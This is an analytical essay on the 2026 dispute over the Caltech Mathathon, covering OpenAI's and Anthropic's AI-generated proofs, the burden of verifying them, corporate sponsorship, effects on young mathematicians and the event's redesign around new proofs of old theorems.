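The letter's signatories predicted that verification would fall on the mathematical community "in the weeks and months after" the Mathathon. The event never took place in the form they opposed, so nobody can test the prediction directly, but it largely held for the companies' own results. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, concluded that the burden of checking the October release was falling on everyone except OpenAI.

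The strongest evidence against the prediction is that OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for 42% of the results, doing most of the work of verifying them itself. It could probably have formalized more before publishing, given how quickly one of its models had formalized the Navier–Stokes proof. Some of the remaining results may lack formal proofs because Mathlib doesn't have the definitions their fields need. But OpenAI knew which results had no formal proof and released them anyway.

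OpenAI also knew that checking the proofs would require experts. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which it published in February with its attempts at an earlier set of First Proof problems, acknowledged that correctness on such problems "is hard to establish without expert review." If a referee needed as much time per manuscript as the First Proof meeting took per solution, the 719 manuscripts remaining after the withdrawals would require more than 850 days of expert work. This estimate is very rough. Lean would reduce the time for some papers, but many of the manuscripts are far longer than the solutions First Proof's problems required.

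A specialist can't easily ignore a claimed solution to the main problem in the field, even though nobody has to check it. A PhD student working on that problem needs to know whether to continue, and other authors need to know whether they can cite the result. OpenAI could reply that it has given mathematicians hundreds of free results that they may use or ignore, but the signatories were right that the papers put pressure on people who never asked for them. After the release, some mathematicians called for a boycott.

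### Whether AI solves conjectures faster

The signatories called the claim that AI can solve conjectures faster than people "empirically dubious". They wrote this before or just as OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, but after the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in May and OpenAI's ten results in August.

At the time, they could point to a gap in the evidence. On August 1, the programmer Simon Willison (Willison, 2026) noted that OpenAI had given the cost of its successes, which he read as under $2,000 each, but not how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. (Chu took the $2,000 to cover all ten.) A company that tries thousands of problems and announces ten successes might be much less capable than it looks. Epoch AI made a similar point and offered its benchmark as a "denominator" for AI's results.

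In its October release, OpenAI disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372 of them, or 9%. It claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372, or roughly 6% of the problems it tried. The model failed on the great majority, but these were open problems that people had also failed to solve, often for decades. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. No group of mathematicians has ever solved more than 200 open problems across the subject at anything like that speed.

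Results on individual famous problems point the same way:

- Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl settled the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, about how little space one needs to turn a needle, in 2025. It was a large part of the work for which Wang won a Fields Medal in July 2026, as Quanta Magazine noted.
- On October 18, 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. A Lean version followed the next day.
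- The Riemann hypothesis fell about six weeks after OpenAI's partial result. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than 160 years.
- In papers dated December 4, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. The main result has a Lean proof.

A defender of the letter could say that people did part of this work. The models started from centuries of human mathematics, including Wang and Zahl's. On the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A mathematician with an AI model thus outpaced mathematicians without one. But the Mathathon's teams would also have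 been mathematicians working with AI models, and most of the October results needed only a prompt.

Mathematicians normally say that someone has solved a conjecture once there is a correct proof or counterexample. In that sense, the signatories' claim was hard to defend in September and plainly wrong by November. AI models now solve many important conjectures faster than people do, though not all. The signatories might also have meant "solve" to include understanding, in which case nobody has yet solved the Riemann hypothesis and their doubt remains reasonable.

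### Three claims about forty hours

The signatories object that forty hours is too short to solve a problem, understand it and communicate the solution. This is probably true of most problems when all three tasks are required, but the objection is much stronger for some of the tasks than for others when they are considered separately.

AI can often solve a problem in forty hours. First Proof's systems had 24 hours for all ten of their problems. Leech and colleagues estimated, very roughly, that each October result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. A Mathathon team with $20,000 in credits could therefore have paid for between 20 and 200 such attempts. At OpenAI's success rate of 9%, that would yield between two and 19 results. The teams would probably have done worse, because they would not have had OpenAI's unreleased model. But even a much lower rate would have produced many papers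 to check across a hundred teams.

Understanding takes longer, and how much longer depends on the problem. About a fifth of the October results are counterexamples, which a specialist can sometimes understand in an afternoon. A long proof in an unfamiliar area can take much longer. If Wilton, a Cambridge professor, expected to spend months on the proofs in and around his own field, undergraduates probably could not understand a comparable result in a weekend. The organizers' plan for teams to defend their work before mathematicians would have revealed this lack of understanding, but it would not have given the teams more time.

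Communicating the result seems to be the slowest part. Even professional mathematicians like Buckmaster and Alpöge wanted several weeks to rewrite a proof they had already checked. First Proof's results suggest that students could not have relied on the models to do the writing. The organizers eventually accepted much of this criticism. Their redesigned event kept the forty hours but gave some teams another two months to revise and write up their work with mentors.

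### Human errors and AI referees

The usual reply to complaints about slop is that human mathematics has the same faults. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles announced in 1993 had a serious gap, which he repaired about a year later with Richard Taylor's help. Long papers often contain smaller, unnoticed mistakes and can be very hard to read. Quanta Magazine reported that when the Mathathon's organizers began looking for old proofs that needed simplifying, they found one from 1963 that runs to more than 250 pages and fills an entire issue of a journal.

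Human authors have also made heavy demands on referees. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal balls in three dimensions is denser than the grocer's stack of oranges. A panel of referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain. Hales took responsibility for removing the remaining doubt. He led a project to formalize the proof, which took more than a decade and finished in 2014. Companies can now do the same job in hours or days, which makes it harder to excuse them for leaving it to others.

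The reply also overlooks the difference in volume. A mathematician who writes two papers a year can't overwhelm a field, even if both are wrong. Referees also learn whose work tends to be reliable and read it accordingly. They can't do this when a company publishes 722 manuscripts in a day with no named authors.

AI could help with the checking that AI-generated proofs require. Some mathematicians already use language models to look for mistakes in their own drafts. First Proof offers some support for this approach, because ProofCouncil, which repeatedly checks its work, did better on both correctness and citations than the model it was mainly built on. But it also cost about 50 times as much, and some of the gain may have come from making more attempts rather than better checking.

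Other evidence is less encouraging. Lee asked ChatGPT about one of OpenAI's high-profile October results, and it called the paper "a serious hallucination." Without an expert's opinion or a formal proof, a reader can't tell whether the paper or the verdict was wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* acknowledges that even people make errors when they evaluate mathematical papers, but says AI evaluations of advanced material are not yet accurate enough to rely on. Epoch AI avoids the issue in its own benchmark by choosing problems whose solutions an ordinary program can check. For now, AI referees seem most useful for finding particular mistakes that a person can then confirm, and a report that finds no mistakes is much weaker evidence that a proof is correct.

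### Giving credit for checking

Marco Trombetti, a mathematician at the University of Naples Federico II, proposed treating checking proofs as a contribution in its own right. His website ProofForum is a public repository where people can post AI-generated proofs and others can find gaps, repair them, add references or vouch for the argument. He distinguished the person who generates a result from those who verify it and those who make it understandable, and suggested that each get a different kind of credit (Trombetti, 2026, *ProofForum*).

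Trombetti calls the last of these tasks "humanization." He wrote that a mathematician who turns a model's fifty pages into a clear five-page argument that others can reuse has made a real intellectual contribution. He welcomed Palomar, a registry of Lean-verified mathematics, but thought that a certificate of correctness would not teach a student why a theorem is true. ProofForum is therefore meant to address the faults that a formal proof does not fix. It could also save effort by recording which problems people have already tried with AI and which attempts failed.

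Trombetti's own use of the site shows how close the proposal comes to what the signatories feared. He has posted AI-generated papers with claimed solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known collection of open problems in group theory, and he has not checked every detail. He says so openly and presents it as part of the experiment. Readers therefore know from the start that the proofs need checking, which is considerably better than announcing the results in a press release, but somebody still has to do that work.

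Whether anyone checks and repairs AI-generated proofs depends mostly on universities. Few young mathematicians can risk spending a month repairing one if hiring committees will count only their own theorems. ProofForum could make their work visible, but it would remain unpaid unless departments or funders rewarded it. AI companies could also pay referees, which would address the complaint about free labor but give the companies influence over the people who judge their results.

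## Company sponsorship and its effect on young mathematicians

The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* says that sponsorship would give AI companies influence over students, much as paying referees would give a company influence over the people who judge its results. It also objects to the amount of money involved and says the event could harm participants.

The organizers replied on September 10 in *A response from Mathathon*. According to 凤凰网, they had not meant to cause such a stir. They argued that events like theirs use modern tools to catch young people's interest, encourage them to stay enthusiastic about mathematics and help them stay hopeful at a confusing time. They also said that they had never run anything this large and were grateful for all the feedback. The organizers have said that sponsors have no say in their decisions.

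That assurance addresses only part of the signatories' worry, because a sponsor that stays out of every decision can still use an event as advertising or get participants used to relying on its products.

### Control over decisions

Nothing so far contradicts the organizers' account that the students had the idea themselves, asked Anthropic for the credits and planned to have mathematicians judge the results.

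A sponsor has some influence even without a vote, because it can withdraw. Organizers who need $2 million in credits have a reason to avoid rules the donors would dislike, such as requiring every team to publish its costs and failed attempts. According to the organizers, OpenAI had no say in their decisions, but when it withdrew, it was at first unclear what would happen to the credits it had promised.

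Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, gave a much more detailed assurance about a different group that month. The nine-member Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) grew out of OpenAI's response to the Fields medalists' declaration, and mathematicians speculated about its independence. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) wrote that nobody else takes part in the group's conversations and that its members are unpaid. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical and legal support. Apart from confidentiality requirements, members had signed nothing limiting what they say in public or whose advice they seek.

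These claims are specific enough to check or contradict. The organizers could have provided similarly checkable information by publishing their agreements with the sponsors. Applicants would particularly have wanted to know whether the companies could train their models on the teams' sessions. A hundred teams' attempts at open problems, together with mathematicians' judgments of which arguments held up, might be valuable training data. Buckmaster's suspicions about Codex had just shown how much mathematicians care about this. The organizers did not mention any such terms on the September 1 home page.

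### Advertising

A company benefits when the winner has used its model, even if it did not choose the winner. Because Anthropic and OpenAI both supplied credits, journalists could easily have covered the event as a contest between Claude and ChatGPT.

The student organizers were already giving the companies publicity on the home page of the Caltech Mathathon. They put "$1M+ AI credits" in the headline, ahead of the invitation to solve an open problem. Two of their three examples of AI progress linked to OpenAI's files, and the third linked to what appears to be Alpöge's personal website. The organizers did not yet list OpenAI as a supporter, and they probably chose these results because they were the most striking ones of the summer, but the examples would have served a sponsor very well.

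Such sponsorship was fairly ordinary for a university hackathon. In May, UC Santa Cruz's engineering school hosted a 24-hour event with the hardware companies NVIDIA and ASUS, where more than 200 students were asked to find new uses for the two companies' AI products (UC Santa Cruz, 2026). UC San Diego's *Claude Hackathon*, also in May, was named after Anthropic's model and offered undergraduates free Claude merchandise.

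Mathematicians have some reason to want a stricter standard. Unlike a student who builds an app on a company's hardware, a Mathathon team would be making a claim about a field of research. Mathematicians who confirmed the team's theorem would also be adding to the reputation of the model it had used. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group critical of the AI companies, made a broader version of this complaint in a statement on the Riemann hypothesis, writing that companies use such milestones as "little more than publicity for the superintelligence that they wish to build" (AHM, 2026). That goes too far, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is valuable to mathematicians whatever Anthropic gains from it, though Anthropic can want both the proof and the publicity.

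AGMAI's experience suggests that independence does not prevent this use. In its *Statements* (2026), AHM complained that OpenAI had claimed legitimacy from the advisory group while ignoring its first recommendation, that companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. If AHM is right, a company can gain prestige from a group that it neither pays nor controls. The organizers' assurance about decisions therefore does not answer the complaint about advertising.

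The organizers could have partly addressed the objection by changing what teams had to submit. At UC San Diego, each team of two had to write one or two pages on the ethical concerns its project raised. The Mathathon could have asked each team to report what it had spent, which attempts had failed and what mistakes the models had made. Students would then have had to examine the tools critically, which the signatories doubted they would do, and the sponsors would have had less flattering material to promote.

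The event turned out to be poor advertising. LAist's *Caltech students organized a ‘Mathathon’ sponsored by Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) appeared on September 30, almost three weeks after OpenAI had left, but its headline still named both companies and ended with "Then came the backlash."

### Dependence on company tools

In their reply, the organizers treat the students' use of modern tools as a benefit, so they do not address the worry that students will come to depend on these tools. A team that spent a weekend with $20,000 in credits would get used to a way of working that few of its members could afford afterwards.

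Medicine offers some evidence that gifts to students have lasting effects. King and colleagues (2013, BMJ) compared doctors who trained at American medical schools before and after the schools restricted gifts from drug companies. Those who trained under restrictions were less likely to prescribe two of the three newly marketed drugs in the study. A ban on AI credits would be harder to justify than a ban on these gifts, because one weekend of free credits is a smaller influence than years of gifts and a mathematician's preference for Claude does not put patients at risk.

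Mathematicians can also avoid relying on any one company. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), an associate professor at Université Paris Cité, described using language models to find references, explain unfamiliar mathematics, write code and attempt proofs. When a model produces a promising argument, he usually gives it to two or three other models and asks them what is wrong with it before reading it critically himself. He does not treat their agreement as conclusive. Someone who works this way can switch AI companies fairly easily.

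Doing without the AI industry altogether is much harder. At First Proof, the one system built on a freely downloadable model made major errors in every answer. AHM warned that companies are asking scientists to entrust their research to "machines that AI corporations control." Idrissi is far more enthusiastic about the tools but is also extremely concerned about their economic and political consequences.

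Universities can build some of the tools themselves. On October 7 Caltech (2026) announced a platform for organizing and supporting mathematical work that it had built with mathematicians and the American Institute of Mathematics. Such a platform can give mathematicians control over how they store and share their work, but they will still depend on the companies if the platform needs a company's model to do the reasoning.

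The Mathathon would have added only slightly to this dependence. Many mathematicians were already paying for AI services, and most of the students who applied had probably used them too.

### What $20,000 in credits would buy

The signatories were right that giving every research mathematician $20,000 in AI credits would be expensive. If there are 100,000 research mathematicians in the world, enough credits for one result each would cost $2 billion, about eight times the yearly budget of the US National Science Foundation's mathematics division in the early 2020s.

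But most AI-generated results seem to cost much less than $20,000.

| Work | Reported or estimated cost | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra at First Proof | $36, with seven problems solved | About $5 |
| ProofCouncil at First Proof | $1,888, with nine problems solved | About $210 |
| OpenAI's August results | About $2,000, for all ten or for each | $200 to $2,000 |
| OpenAI's October results | $100 to $1,000 per attempt | About $1,100 to $11,000, including failures |
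| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | $15 million at customer prices | $15 million |

The August range covers both Chu's and Willison's readings of OpenAI's figure. The October range applies Leech and colleagues' rough estimate to all 4,000 or so problems OpenAI tried, assuming that failures cost as much as successes.

The August figure leaves out failed attempts. If OpenAI's success rate in August was the same as in October, about one in eleven, each result cost roughly $2,150 to $21,500 once failures are included. At the upper end, a Mathathon team's $20,000 would have fallen just short of paying for one result. The $36 figure from First Proof does include failures, but the foundation had chosen problems with short known proofs, so an open problem would probably cost more.

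None of these figures include staff time. People at OpenAI prepared the August manuscripts, and 30 experts each spent two days grading First Proof's answers. If a day of an expert's time is worth $500, the grading cost $30,000, or at least $600 per solution. GPT-6 Astra produced its solutions for $3.60 each. On these assumptions, checking a solution cost more than 160 times as much as generating it, so the signatories' complaint about unpaid labor concerns a much larger expense than the credits.

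The figures also do not show what the models cost to develop. Training a frontier model costs at least hundreds of millions of dollars, which a company can spread across very many customers. A mathematician who wants to use a model needs to know only its price, though that price could rise if the company has been attracting users by charging less than its full costs.

For fairness, it matters most whether "the public could do this and at what cost," as Gilbert put it in *First Proof, Second Proof*. By that measure, ordinary AI-assisted research is becoming affordable. A mathematician at a poor university may be able to spend a few dollars on an attempt at a lemma, and would benefit more than most from a model that can explain an unfamiliar field. In the laboratory sciences, $20,000 is a modest equipment budget.

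The inequity is much greater for the most ambitious work. Mathematics has traditionally been cheap, so a person with a library and time to think could compete with a rich department. Hardly any department can spend $15 million on one theorem, and none can buy access to a model that a company keeps for itself. The Mathathon would have reduced this gap slightly by giving accepted teams free credits wherever they came from, but only for a hundred teams and a limited time. The signatories were right to worry about financial inequity, though the $20,000 was a weak example of it.

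### How early-career mathematicians see their prospects

The signatories and the organizers both claimed to be looking after young mathematicians. An October 2026 survey suggests that many young mathematicians were discouraged. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three MIT researchers, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

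If the 268 respondents were a random sample, the true share would probably be within six points of 70%. The larger uncertainty is about who answered, because people who are worried about AI have more reason to fill in a survey about it. The average of four or five respondents per institution is also too few to show much about any one department. The 70% includes people whose chances of staying fell only slightly as well as those who had almost decided to leave. Some may have expected fewer jobs, and others may have lost interest in the work.

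Almost all respondents answered before October 6, so the survey mostly missed the reaction to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, and it came too early to capture the reaction to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The mood may well have worsened since, but measuring the change would require a second survey.

The result does not favor either side in the dispute over the Mathathon. The organizers could say that discouraged students need events that give them hope, and the signatories could say that publicity for AI-generated proofs discouraged them. Respondents were judging their careers, and their answers do not show whether one student event would have made them more or less likely to stay.

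An anonymous PhD student wrote on Proofs and Prompts about a mathematician who found it "paradoxical" that anybody would avoid a field during a scientific revolution. The student said this view "completely misses the point of why I do mathematics." The organizers' weekend of prompting frontier models is unlikely to restore that student's enthusiasm, though it might inspire a student who enjoys building things with AI.

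The mathematician was probably Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut, the letter's 31st signatory, who recognized the remark as his own. In *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”*, Lozano-Robledo (2026) wrote that many students think the same way and plan to leave academia. He had earlier warned that mathematics was about to lose an entire generation. He regards the companies' arms race as a publicity stunt, but thinks mathematicians must learn to coexist with language models and sees many reasons for optimism. He asked the organizers to suspend their event, but his aims for keeping young people in the field are very close to theirs.

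Mathematicians also disagree about whether to keep some problems for people to solve. Juhász (2026), in *AI and Mathematics*, shares the fear for jobs. He argues that the profession should preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but should not leave problems unsolved "merely to protect a familiar way of working." This principle is reasonable for the subject as a whole, but it is less help to a PhD student who needs a new thesis problem, and perhaps another year of funding, because someone else has just solved the old one with AI.

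### Reputations and the effect of the warning

The signatories warned that taking part in an event so closely tied to Anthropic and OpenAI "could plausibly negatively impact the future reputations of participants." This would happen only if someone held participation against them, such as a professor reading PhD applications or a committee choosing a postdoc. The people most likely to do so share the signatories' view of AI companies, and several early signatories were senior professors who probably have a say in such decisions.

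The letter could have helped to cause the harm it predicted. Before September, a line about the Mathathon on an application would have meant little to most mathematicians. Afterwards, many would have recognized the Mathathon as the event that hundreds of their colleagues had called harmful. Some students may also have decided not to apply, or to leave the event off their CVs, because the letter had convinced them that it was risky.

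However, a student who joined a company-sponsored event might have met with disapproval even without the letter. In early August, Chu had already urged mathematicians to refuse all gifts from AI companies, and in October AHM asked them to stop working with OpenAI. It was fair to tell applicants about this risk. The signatories wrote only that harm was plausible, and they did not threaten anyone.

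The signatories could easily have reduced the risk to students' careers by promising not to hold participation against them. The promise would have fitted their argument, which presented participants as victims of the companies, since it makes little sense to penalize people for being exploited. Nobody seems to have documented a student losing a position over the Mathathon, but such cases would be hard to detect because committees rarely explain their rejections.

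The risk also varied because opinion in the profession was divided. Mathematicians such as Idrissi write openly about using AI in their research, and some departments may see experience with it as an advantage. The organizers were probably more exposed than the participants. The signatories did not name the organizers in the letter, but press coverage soon made some of them known well beyond Caltech.

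### Exploitation and the students' own choice

People usually call a deal exploitative when one side takes unfair advantage of the other, even if the weaker side agreed to the deal and gains from it. That many students applied therefore does not settle whether the companies would have exploited them.

The terms do not look especially unfair, since students often give up weekends to hackathons for much less. A team of four working for 40 hours would have received $20,000 in credits, or $125 per person per hour. The credits were not wages, since students could spend them only on the sponsors' models, but participants would also have met leading mathematicians and had a chance at prizes.

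The signatories' better argument is that companies would take credit for the students' efforts. Journalists do tend to put the company first. For example, the headline of a New York Times report on the Riemann hypothesis calls Alpöge an "Anthropic Mathematician" without naming him. Alpöge works for Anthropic, so a student whose theorem the press presented as Claude's achievement would have a stronger complaint. The organizers could have reduced this risk by requiring sponsors to name the team in any announcement.

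According to the organizers, young people were choosing to spend a weekend on mathematics with the newest tools, which raises the question of whether anyone else should make that choice for them. Sinclair (2026), who teaches at Purdue University, defends such choices in general terms in *Free Inquiry in Mathematics*. He values expert guidance but argues that expertise does not entitle mathematicians to decide who may inquire. He thinks people should be free to follow a question, or "ask a machine what happens," without the approval of a company or a "mandarin class of caretakers."

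The signatories were concerned about the participants' future careers. The applicants were presumably almost all adults, and an adult can weigh a small career risk against the attractions of the event. Undergraduates may know little about how hiring committees think, but the remedy is to tell them. By asking the organizers to cancel, the signatories were trying to take the choice away from every applicant, including those who had heard the warning and still wanted to come.

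Sinclair's argument is weaker against the signatories' other concerns. Freedom to explore a problem does not include a right to have others check the answer, and a PhD student who loses a thesis problem to a Mathathon team never agreed to take part. The argument also does not resolve Chu's cooperation problem, that some students may use AI only because their rivals do. These concerns are reasons to regulate what teams publish and how they treat other people's work in progress, but they do not show that adult students need protection from their own decision to attend.

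## OpenAI's withdrawal and what became of the event

Participation remained open after the letter came out, but within three weeks the organizers had replaced the event students had applied for. On Thursday, September 10, the day Proofs and Prompts posted the letter and the organizers' reply, Dan Roberts, a research lead at OpenAI, announced on X that the company would no longer sponsor the Mathathon.

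### What Roberts conceded

"We recognize that the rapid progress of AI in mathematics is disruptive," Roberts wrote in the post, as quoted by McKay. Roberts said OpenAI had considered "concerns raised by members of the mathematics community" and wanted to engage more with mathematicians on how to integrate the technology and "communicate its impacts."

Roberts acknowledged that mathematicians' concerns had influenced the decision. His remark about communication suggests that OpenAI thought it could have handled its announcements better. But in the passages that McKay and 凤凰网 quoted, he accepted none of the letter's accusations, including that OpenAI had scooped people, that it had left others to check its proofs, and that the Mathathon would do harm. "Disruptive" is a much milder word than the signatories' "destructive," and technology companies often use it as praise.

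OpenAI engaged more with mathematicians afterwards through the advisory group AGMAI, though Hairer's account of the group's origin suggests that the letter had little to do with it. The company had stopped sponsoring one student event, but it continued the conduct that much of the letter was about. Less than four weeks after leaving the Mathathon, it released its 722 manuscripts, which AHM called "a demonstration of power."

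### The credits OpenAI took back

OpenAI had matched Anthropic's $1 million, so it was providing $10,000 of each team's $20,000. According to 凤凰网, it was unclear on September 10 what would happen to OpenAI's share.

The organizers could have held the event without the money, since they had first advertised it with only about half as much funding. Each team could then have paid for half as many attempts at an open problem.

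OpenAI had just put an effort worth $15 million at customer prices into the Navier–Stokes problem, so it gave up little by leaving. Its withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of how seriously it took the criticism.

### How far the letter caused the withdrawal

OpenAI withdrew one day after the letter's release, but also two days after announcing its Navier–Stokes proof and starting a bitter dispute over credit. On the evening of September 9, it was still issuing statements about Buckmaster's data.

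Other mathematicians responded to OpenAI around the same time. On September 10 the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the proof a milestone but raised questions about authorship, credit and open access to research tools. The Fields medalists published their much harsher declaration on September 11, after what Tao described as a week of discussions among themselves. OpenAI may have heard it was coming, but there is no evidence that it did.

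The best reason to think the letter led to OpenAI's withdrawal is that the signatories had objected specifically to the sponsorship. They had not asked OpenAI to leave, but withdrawing was an obvious response. Leaving a student hackathon does nothing to settle who deserves credit for a theorem about fluids, and neither Buckmaster nor Alpöge seems to have asked OpenAI to withdraw.

Anthropic's behavior suggests that the dispute was a second cause. The signatories criticized both companies and named both as sponsors, but only OpenAI was accused of mistreating Buckmaster and Alpöge. Anthropic was still on the Mathathon's website as a top sponsor after OpenAI had gone. If the letter alone had been enough to drive a sponsor out within a day, both would probably have left. However, this compares only two companies, and they differed in other ways. For example, Anthropic had been the first to back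 the students and may have felt more committed to them.

OpenAI probably would not have left without the letter, and the Navier–Stokes dispute probably made it leave sooner. OpenAI had already been accused of taking academics' work, so it had good reason to avoid a second argument with mathematicians, especially one it could end so easily. OpenAI's internal messages from that week could show whether this is right. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered Business Insider's request for comment, according to McKay.

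### Anthropic and the other sponsors

Quanta Magazine reported on October 22 that Anthropic and the organizers "mutually decided to part ways" shortly after OpenAI's exit. The article gives no date, but Anthropic was still on the website when McKay wrote on September 11, and the organizers announced a new format on September 28. LAist wrote on September 30 that both companies "were set to sponsor" the event, which also suggests that Anthropic had left by then.

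Neither side seems to have explained the decision in public. By then the students were talking to their critics, who would have found it hard to accept an event that Anthropic paid for. Anthropic may also have lost interest once the students began considering a contest without open problems. "Mutually decided" is compatible with either explanation, and with Anthropic wanting to avoid the attention OpenAI was getting.

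Nobody seems to have reported whether the other nine supporters listed on the Caltech Mathathon's home page on September 1 stayed, left or were asked to contribute to the new version.

Caltech does not seem to have taken a public position on the letter or the sponsors. The administration could presumably have stopped the event, since the students planned to hold it on campus and used a Caltech email address. The signatories had not asked the administration to do so, and a Caltech professor helped find a compromise instead.

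### The talks between critics and organizers

That professor was Sergei Gukov, a mathematical physicist who has used machine learning in his own research. According to Quanta Magazine, he and Terence Tao persuaded the organizers and some of the signatories, most of them graduate students, to start talking. The talks were just beginning when OpenAI left, so the loss of its credits cannot have prompted them.

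The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* says that some signatories had already proposed changes, "to unsatisfactory effect." By the later talks, the students knew that hundreds of mathematicians objected, and two respected researchers who were open to AI were mediating. During those talks, the organizers also lost the two sponsors whose involvement the critics minded most. It is hard to say which of these changes mattered most, but the letter at least helped make the students aware of how many mathematicians objected.

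Mayla Ward, a Caltech graduate student who had signed the letter, suggested that teams look for new proofs of old results, and both sides eventually accepted the idea. "We realized you didn't have to solve an open problem to push mathematics forward," organizer Brian Zhao told Quanta Magazine. Tao thought the two sides had disagreed less than early reports suggested, because everyone involved wanted to advance mathematics. He had helped bring about the agreement, so he had some reason to describe the quarrel as small, but the speed of the settlement supports his view. The two sides issued a joint statement on his blog on September 28, 19 days after the letter came out.

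Only some of the signatories took part, and they could not speak for the rest. The letter kept gaining support after OpenAI left. Zhao said that 2,000 mathematicians had signed it, up from 771 on September 10, and Quanta Magazine put the number at several thousand. The signatories do not seem to have voted on the new format.

Quanta Magazine also reported that Chu drafted the letter, but did not say whether Chu joined the talks. The compromise is compatible even with Chu's more radical essays. Chu had proposed a moratorium on asking language models to prove *novel* theorems, which, read literally, would allow a new proof of an old theorem. Chu had also wanted mathematicians to refuse gifts from AI companies, and the two largest were now gone.

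### New proofs of old theorems

Mathematicians value a new proof of a known theorem when it is shorter or clearer than the old one, or when it connects two subjects. For example, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the prime number theorem, which describes how thinly the primes are spread among large numbers, in 1896. In 1980 Donald Newman found a proof of a few pages that a student with one course in complex analysis can follow, so far more people can now understand why the theorem is true.

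Teams can do less damage with this task than with open problems. If a team makes a mistake, nobody would believe a false theorem as a result, because the statement already has a proof. A PhD student working on an open conjecture has little to fear from the contest. AI companies also have less to advertise, since few newspapers would report that a model had shortened a proof from the 1960s.

Some of the old problems remain. A language model may have been trained on several proofs of a well-known theorem, and a team could present one of them as new without realizing it. Only a specialist can tell a new proof from an old one in different notation, so attribution may be harder to judge than in the original contest. People can also be scooped on a new proof of a known theorem. Selberg and Erdős quarreled in 1948 over an elementary proof of the prime number theorem, a result that had been known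 for half a century.

Zhao's list of long proofs for teams to simplify includes Walter Feit and John Thompson's 250-page proof of the odd order theorem, from 1963. The theorem states that every finite group with an odd number of elements can be built up in steps from commutative groups, in which the order in which two elements are combined does not matter. A team led by Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof in 2012 after six years of work, so correctness is no longer in question. Specialists have reorganized the argument over the decades, but it is still long.

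This makes it a good example of the new event's purpose, but probably a poor problem to set. A 20-page proof would delight group theorists and make the news, but most teams would be better off with a theorem whose proof is long because nobody has tried to improve it.

The new task also suits the events of October better than the old one. After OpenAI's release, a few more solved problems from a student contest would have added little. Readers complained far more about the quality of the explanations, which the redesigned Mathathon asks teams to work on.

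### The new backers

Quanta Magazine reported that two new backers, the SAIR Foundation and XTX Markets, provided money and logistical support. SAIR, short for Society for Artificial Intelligence Research, is a nonprofit that Tao leads, and XTX Markets is an algorithmic trading firm.

SAIR had previously run a very different mathematical contest. Lifeboat Foundation's *Terence Tao Announces the 1st SAIR competition* describes a collection of 22 million yes-or-no questions in algebra. The strongest models could answer such questions with 95% accuracy, while weak, freely available models often did no better than chance. Contestants had to write a "cheat sheet" of instructions to help a weak model answer correctly. In a second stage, they had to produce proofs or disproofs in Lean.

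A computer can grade both stages of SAIR's earlier contest but can't score the clarity of a proof, so that contest is only modest preparation for this one. Its goal was similar, however, because contestants had to condense something a powerful model could do into a short, easy-to-use form.

SAIR's involvement could also reduce the teams' dependence on AI companies. In October, UCLA's *Mathematicians develop their own AI tools amid concerns over commercial models* described Open Math OS, a platform that gives mathematicians open-source models, cloud computing and collaboration tools. UCLA credited it to a nonprofit that Tao founded, presumably SAIR. Teams using it would not have to give their drafts to a company like OpenAI, as Buckmaster worried they would with Codex. But it is unclear whether the Mathathon's teams would use this platform, or Claude and ChatGPT paid for by someone else.

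XTX Markets has its own interest in AI. It uses machine learning to trade, and in 2023 it created a $10 million prize fund for openly shared models that can solve Olympiad problems. But it does not sell a chatbot to mathematicians, so it has much less to gain than Anthropic or OpenAI from a winning team's choice of model.

### What happened in November

Under the new plan, the organizers would announce the problems and teams would tackle them in a 40-hour session, "hackathon style." Mentors would then spend two months helping some of the teams to improve their results and write them up. The organizers first scheduled the event for October 9, then moved it to October 30 and later to mid-November.

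The public record does not make clear whether they held it then. The most recent account is from the podcast Learning Curve. Its late-November notes link to a website for the "Caltech x SAIR Mathathon" and describe the quarrel at some length, but give no date, number of teams or winner. Nobody seems to have published the results elsewhere by early December.

The absence of final results is unsurprising, because if the 40 hours took place in mid-November, the selected teams have until about mid-January 2027 to finish writing. The lack of even a short report on the weekend itself is more surprising, given the amount of coverage in September. The organizers may have postponed again, or they may have held a quiet event that journalists ignored because the dispute was over.

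### The new format and the letter's five concerns

The organizers' plan largely addresses the five concerns the signatories listed, but it is too early to judge how well it works.

| Concern | Change in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slop mathematics and the arms race | Old theorems in place of open problems, with mentors for some teams | Partly met |
| Corporate interests | OpenAI and Anthropic no longer sponsors | Met, if the smaller AI companies also left |
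| Forty hours too short | Two more months for some teams | Partly met |
| Misinformation about research | New proofs count as progress | Met |
| Care for young mathematicians | No tie to the two companies, with mentors for some teams | Partly met |

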